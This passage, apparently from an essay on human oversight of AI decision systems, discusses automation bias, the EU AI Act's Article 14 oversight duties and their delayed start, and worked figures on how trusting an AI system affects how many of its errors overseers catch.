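Allegheny County's experience is one reply to Green's first point. Its workers caught some errors in a real system, where the decisions affected children. But they had sources of information that many overseers lack, and they still investigated most of the calls that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. The evidence supports oversight under favourable conditions, which is compatible with his demand that agencies show that oversight works in each case.

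Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Increasing an overseer's trust provides none of these, and it could weaken her access to the facts if it leads her to stop looking at them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of the criticism but still supports oversight. It warns that adding a person to a decision does not in itself improve the outcome and should not serve to deflect accountability for the system. It says organisations must design oversight around the limits of the system and the people who use it. Green's second point still applies to any organisation that claims to have done this but has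 not measured the result.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its stated aim, quoted by Langer, Lazar and Baum, is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

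These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

An overseer can meet the requirement to be aware of automation bias and still be unable to tell which outputs are wrong. If reminding her of the bias only makes her more sceptical, the reminder undoes the effect of building trust. In the example, she would catch 15 more errors but make about 142 more needless overrides. Several of the warnings that Bo and colleagues attached to a language model's advice similarly reduced reliance on both correct and incorrect advice. Article 14 does not mention the opposite tendency, to reject correct outputs, although the recruiters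 with the 85% AI lost far more accuracy through needless overrides than they gained by catching errors.

The article does require oversight to be effective, and one way to give that requirement meaning would be to test whether it is met. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* objects that the Act assumes providers have designed their systems so that oversight works, and calls for tests, in each high-risk use, of whether people take good advice and ignore or correct poor advice. A provider that raised overseers' trust uniformly could improve their results on good advice but fail the test on poor advice.

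Technical standards may determine how providers comply. A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (EN 18229-1) is under development, according to VDE, a German engineering association. It is meant to cover how providers build oversight into a system, what measures organisations using the system take, and what competence overseers need. VDE's outline does not include a test of how many errors overseers catch.

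### When errors become rarer

As a system improves, the overseer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to leave alone. The next table applies the same change in trust to systems with different error rates. Building trust does harm if one missed error is worse than the number of needless overrides shown in the last column.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Extra errors missed per 1,000 outputs | Needless overrides avoided | Break-even cost |
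|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 120 | 2 |
| 5% | 15 | 142.5 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 3 | 148.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | about 150 | about 500 |

The case for building trust therefore gets stronger as errors become rarer, as long as the remaining errors are no more harmful and no harder to spot than the earlier ones. Neither condition is certain. If a better system stops making obvious mistakes first, the mistakes that remain will be the ones an overseer is least likely to notice.

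As a system becomes more accurate, oversight also becomes less useful unless the overseer's sensitivity improves. Suppose a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a needless override, and an overseer with a d' of 1.1 always sets her criterion to minimise total harm. If 5% of outputs are wrong, she should override about 72% of the wrong ones and 31% of the right ones, which removes 43% of the harm the system would do alone. If 1% are wrong, she should override only 18% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones, which removes just 7% of the harm, whereas with a d' of 2.2 she would remove 48%. Once a system is this accurate, helping the overseer recognise errors can reduce harm far more than adjusting how much she trusts the system.

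Her sensitivity may well decline. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who let AI systems do their thinking may lose both the skill and the motivation to solve problems themselves. The call workers in Allegheny County had learned to judge calls without a score. As workers like them retire, fewer of their replacements will have had that practice.

A low error rate can also rise suddenly, as it did for some scores in Allegheny County. If a fault raises the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 20%, the break-even cost falls from 49.5 to 2. An overseer who trusted the system to the right degree before the fault now trusts it far too much, and she may check it too seldom to notice, as Lee and See warn of trusted automation. Ibrahim and colleagues add that when many organisations use the same system, one fault can affect them all at once.

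When errors are rare, it is difficult to find out whether building trust has harmed oversight. An employer would need to observe an overseer with about 40 wrong outputs before the change and 40 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in her rate of catching errors from 60% to 30%. That means about 800 outputs each time if 5% are wrong, and about 40,000 if 0.1% are wrong. Somebody would also have to establish independently which outputs were wrong. The employer could instead insert known errors, as the researchers did in the trials with doctors. But inserting many may make the overseer more sceptical than usual, and if they don't resemble the system's own mistakes, catching them is weak evidence that she would catch real ones.
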